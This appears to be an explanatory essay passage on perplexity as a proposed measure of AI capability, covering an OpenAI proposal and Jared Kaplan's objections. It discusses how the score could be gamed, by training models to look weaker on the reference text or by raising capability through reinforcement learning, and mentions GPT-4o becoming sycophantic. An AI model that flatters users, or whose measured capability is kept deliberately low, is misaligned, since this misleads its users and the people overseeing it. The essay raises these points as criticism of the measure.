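perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N).

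For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 1.

This has some advantages over an ordinary benchmark. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, any new text can serve as a held-out test, and the score keeps improving in small steps instead of suddenly reaching 100%. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which OpenAI published a week before the proposal, records how well its models predicted the company's own code. thezvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI also called on others to publish their figures.

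Jared Kaplan of Anthropic did so on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Even the choice of tokens can change the score. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with a perplexity of 4, and another gives the passage the same probability but splits it into 125 longer tokens, the second model's perplexity is 16, because 4^250 equals 16^125. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring prediction per character, but they would also have to agree on a text. A company could then make its models look weaker than they were by training them on less material resembling that text.

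Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. OpenAI's record covers base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't gone through the later stages of training. A company whose base model had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to make it much better at programming or research, without changing its official perplexity. The limit would then encourage companies to rely more on the stage of training in which GPT-4o became sycophantic.

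A better measure of capability might answer Kaplan's objections, but companies would still have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard. They could use the measure to determine when they had to prove that their safeguards worked, but not how to prove it, because two models with the same perplexity can behave very differently.
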